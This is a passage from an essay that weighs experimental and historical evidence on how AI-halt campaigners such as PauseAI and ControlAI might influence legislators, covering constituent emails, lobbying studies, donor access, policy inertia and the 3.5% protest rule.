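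The experiments also don't account for the harm to victims of violent tactics, the prison sentences or any crackdown on peaceful groups, so a small gain in the moderates' popularity would be a very poor argument for violence.

### Three emails in New Hampshire

Messages from constituents have the best experimental support of any method AI campaigners use, though the evidence comes from a few small tests. In the first, Bergan (2009) had volunteers email randomly chosen state legislators in New Hampshire before a vote. Each legislator received only about three emails. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, the emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points.

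Bergan and Rick Cole later tested phone calls to legislators in Michigan. Those who received calls were 11 to 12% more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). They received 22, 33 or 65 calls each. The effect was slightly weaker among those who received 65, but the sample was too small to tell whether extra calls stopped helping.

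Three emails were enough to make a difference in New Hampshire because each legislator represents only about 3,000 people. The same rate of one email per 1,000 residents would mean roughly 100 emails to a British MP and 760 to a member of the US House of Representatives. This scaling is crude, but the British figure is close to Friends of the Earth's experience that about 200 postcards were usually enough to persuade an MP. By May 2026, ControlAI's supporters had sent around 15 emails per MP and perhaps 280 per member of Congress. A congressional office may now receive 3,000 messages a week, so 280 would be less than it receives in a day.

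The New Hampshire and Michigan volunteers also asked legislators for an immediate action, a vote for a particular bill. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that ControlAI's standard letter instead expresses general concern about extinction, which a lawmaker can share without taking any action.

The same analysis estimates that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages, with a plausible range of 810,000 to 17 million. By that estimate, the roughly 150,000 messages that ControlAI's supporters had sent to Congress would have had about a 7% chance of changing the outcome of one vote if they had all concerned the same bill. But the model extrapolates to Congress from one bill in each of two state legislatures. It also assumes an ordinary bill that might pass with a few extra votes, whereas the Sanders–Casar ban is nowhere near passing.

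Campaigners may need fewer letters if they can show lawmakers what their voters think in another way. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending plans. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. This supports both PauseAI's view that politicians respond to voters and ControlAI's view that politicians often lack information, in this case about their voters.

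Public opinion has limited influence on how legislators vote, though. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators with referendums in which their constituents had decided the same questions. The legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did. Matsusaka found no reliable evidence that close elections or media attention made them more responsive.

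This is a problem for PauseAI's argument that voters must make action worthwhile, since that pressure should work best in competitive seats. Matsusaka's evidence favours electing people who already agree with you. But it is observational and covers only laws that went to a referendum, which tend to be prominent and divisive. A legislator with no opinion on superintelligence may be easier to influence than one with a long record on taxes.

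### Getting a meeting

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether people get more access to powerful people in Congress when they are identified as donors. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 House offices, asking each to meet about a dozen of its members who wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had donated to political campaigns. The emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices called them donors, and the other emails called them constituents.

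About half the offices agreed to some kind of meeting, whether with a constituent group or a donor group. But only 2.4% of the constituent groups met the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5% of the donor groups. These are about three offices out of 127 and eight out of 64, so the fivefold gap is imprecise, though Kalla and Broockman show that chance is unlikely to explain it.

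PauseAI US volunteers will therefore probably meet mostly junior staff, at least if they ask by email. ControlAI also met mostly staff in Washington. But CREDO sent each office just two emails, and a persistent volunteer could probably do better. The experiment also measured only access. Nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in the same proportions in both groups, but nine is too few to show whether better meetings change anyone's position.

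### When lobbyists had no effect

The most discouraging evidence for ControlAI comes from *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), which reports four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures. None found that a lobbyist's information made legislators more supportive.

The first experiment is the most relevant because it tested in-person meetings. A disabled veteran who was well known in a southern legislature briefed randomly chosen members on bills to help veterans, and met 22 of the 24 assigned to him. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on and 16.3% of the bills in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimated his effect at −1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. A gain of more than three points is therefore unlikely.

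They also report that the same information worked when a member of the legislature's own staff delivered it. Support was 26.7% in the raw figures, but the staffer happened to receive two of the more popular bills. The adjusted effect is only 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that lawmakers trust their own staff more than lobbyists.

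The other three experiments, on emails about education funding in a northern state, are poor tests of lobbying in general. They measured whether a legislator tweeted in support. In two of them, the control group also received an email asking for a tweet, so the comparison shows only that adding a page of research made no difference. In the last one, nobody in either group tweeted.

In an experiment reported in *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), a lobbying firm approached randomly chosen offices in a state legislature about an education budget item. According to Camp and colleagues' summary, taking a legislator's aide to dinner raised the legislator's public support by 12 percentage points, while talking to the aide in the capitol building did not raise it. One of the researchers, Pamela Lopez, was a partner at a lobbying firm, as Sadhwani, Lopez and colleagues note in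 *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. The study covers one issue in one state, but its result matches what many lobbyists say about the value of relationships.

ControlAI's conversion rate of nearly half looks much better than this, but there was no control group, and signing is a smaller commitment than co-sponsoring a bill that might spend public money.

Legislators in the southern experiment already understood veterans' benefits, and the briefings added detail, whereas many of the people ControlAI met had never heard the arguments about superintelligence. New information should matter more to people who start with none, so Camp and colleagues' results do not refute ControlAI's method. They do suggest that it will become less effective as politicians learn about AI from the news. Camp and colleagues also note that lobbyists may have more influence when they help draft a bill than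 when they recruit supporters for a finished one. That fits ControlAI's record in Britain, where its clearest achievement was writing the bill that Alex Sobel introduced.

An experiment by Yan (2020) compared the two routes directly. Phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. This result favours PauseAI's approach, although a single phone call is a much weaker form of lobbying than a half-hour briefing.

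### The advantage of doing nothing

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of them. Most of those issues involved far less ambitious changes than a ban on an industry's main product. A change has to get past every committee, both chambers and the president, so defenders of the existing policy can win by delaying.

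According to *Writing Your Representatives*, the book also found that spending on lobbying and campaign donations did not predict who won. Baumgartner's team still doubted that money was irrelevant. Wealthy interests often fight each other, and rich and poor groups often join the same side, which would hide any effect of money. The finding may therefore offer only limited reassurance to groups with as little money as PauseAI. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. This is somewhat encouraging for campaigners preparing for a sudden opportunity, though it does not show that their preparations would cause the change.

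Current policy allows companies to train more powerful models, so this inertia works against a halt. If a halt became law, the inertia would help campaigners, because the companies would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law.

### Why 3.5% is not a target

StopAI's hope of winning with 3.5% of the population rests on historical evidence rather than experiments. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied more than 300 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupying power or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and treats the figure as a rule of thumb.

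Very few campaigns get 3.5% of the population onto the streets. Those that do may be facing a government that has already lost most of its support, in which case the large turnout is partly a result of the government's weakness. The same turnout against a popular government might achieve much less.

Bringing down a regime also has little in common with passing a law. A dictator cannot stay in power without the loyalty of soldiers, police and civil servants, and huge crowds can make them change sides. An AI halt needs legislators to pass a law, inspectors to enforce it and rival governments to do the same. Even if 12 million Americans marched and Congress passed a halt, Chinese laboratories could continue their work.

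Passing an ordinary law in a democracy can take far fewer people. When the British government announced its climate bill, 130,000 people, about 0.2% of the population, had written to their MPs. Yet millions of Americans voted for a nuclear freeze and did not get one. The attitude of the opposition party in Britain, and of the White House in the US, mattered more than whether the movement had reached a particular size.

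### What a small movement can borrow

The experiments with constituents apply best to campaigns for a halt in AI development. Politicians can notice a few dozen messages about superintelligence because hardly anyone writes to them about it, and the method does not require a famous organisation. PauseAI would probably get more from 200 people in one constituency writing about a specific amendment than from thousands of general emails spread across fourteen countries. The effect might still be smaller than in New Hampshire, because AI companies would be lobbying on the other side.

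Butler and Nickerson's method may suit AI campaigners even better, since they have plenty of sympathetic national polls but very few marchers. They could pay for surveys in particular constituencies and send each MP the local result. The surveys would have to ask whether voters support a binding halt and how much the issue would affect their votes. The results could hurt the campaign if voters liked the idea but didn't care about it.

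Smaller demands also have a better record. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) catalogues disputes over AI, including two in which the protesters got what they wanted. Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and in 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, opposed a data centre, and in October 2024 the town's aldermen removed data centres from its permitted land uses. The catalogue cannot prove that protest caused either decision, but in both cases the protesters had direct leverage over those who could grant the demand, as employees or as local voters. Guido Reichstadter, whose hunger strike outside Anthropic is in the same catalogue, had no such leverage over the company.

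ControlAI could test its method now. It could choose 600 MPs it had not yet contacted about a new request, such as support for a particular clause, and approach a random half. If 7% of the others supported the clause anyway, and contact doubled that to 14%, ControlAI would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would have to count every MP it approached, including those who refused a meeting, and delay contacting the other 300 until it had the result.
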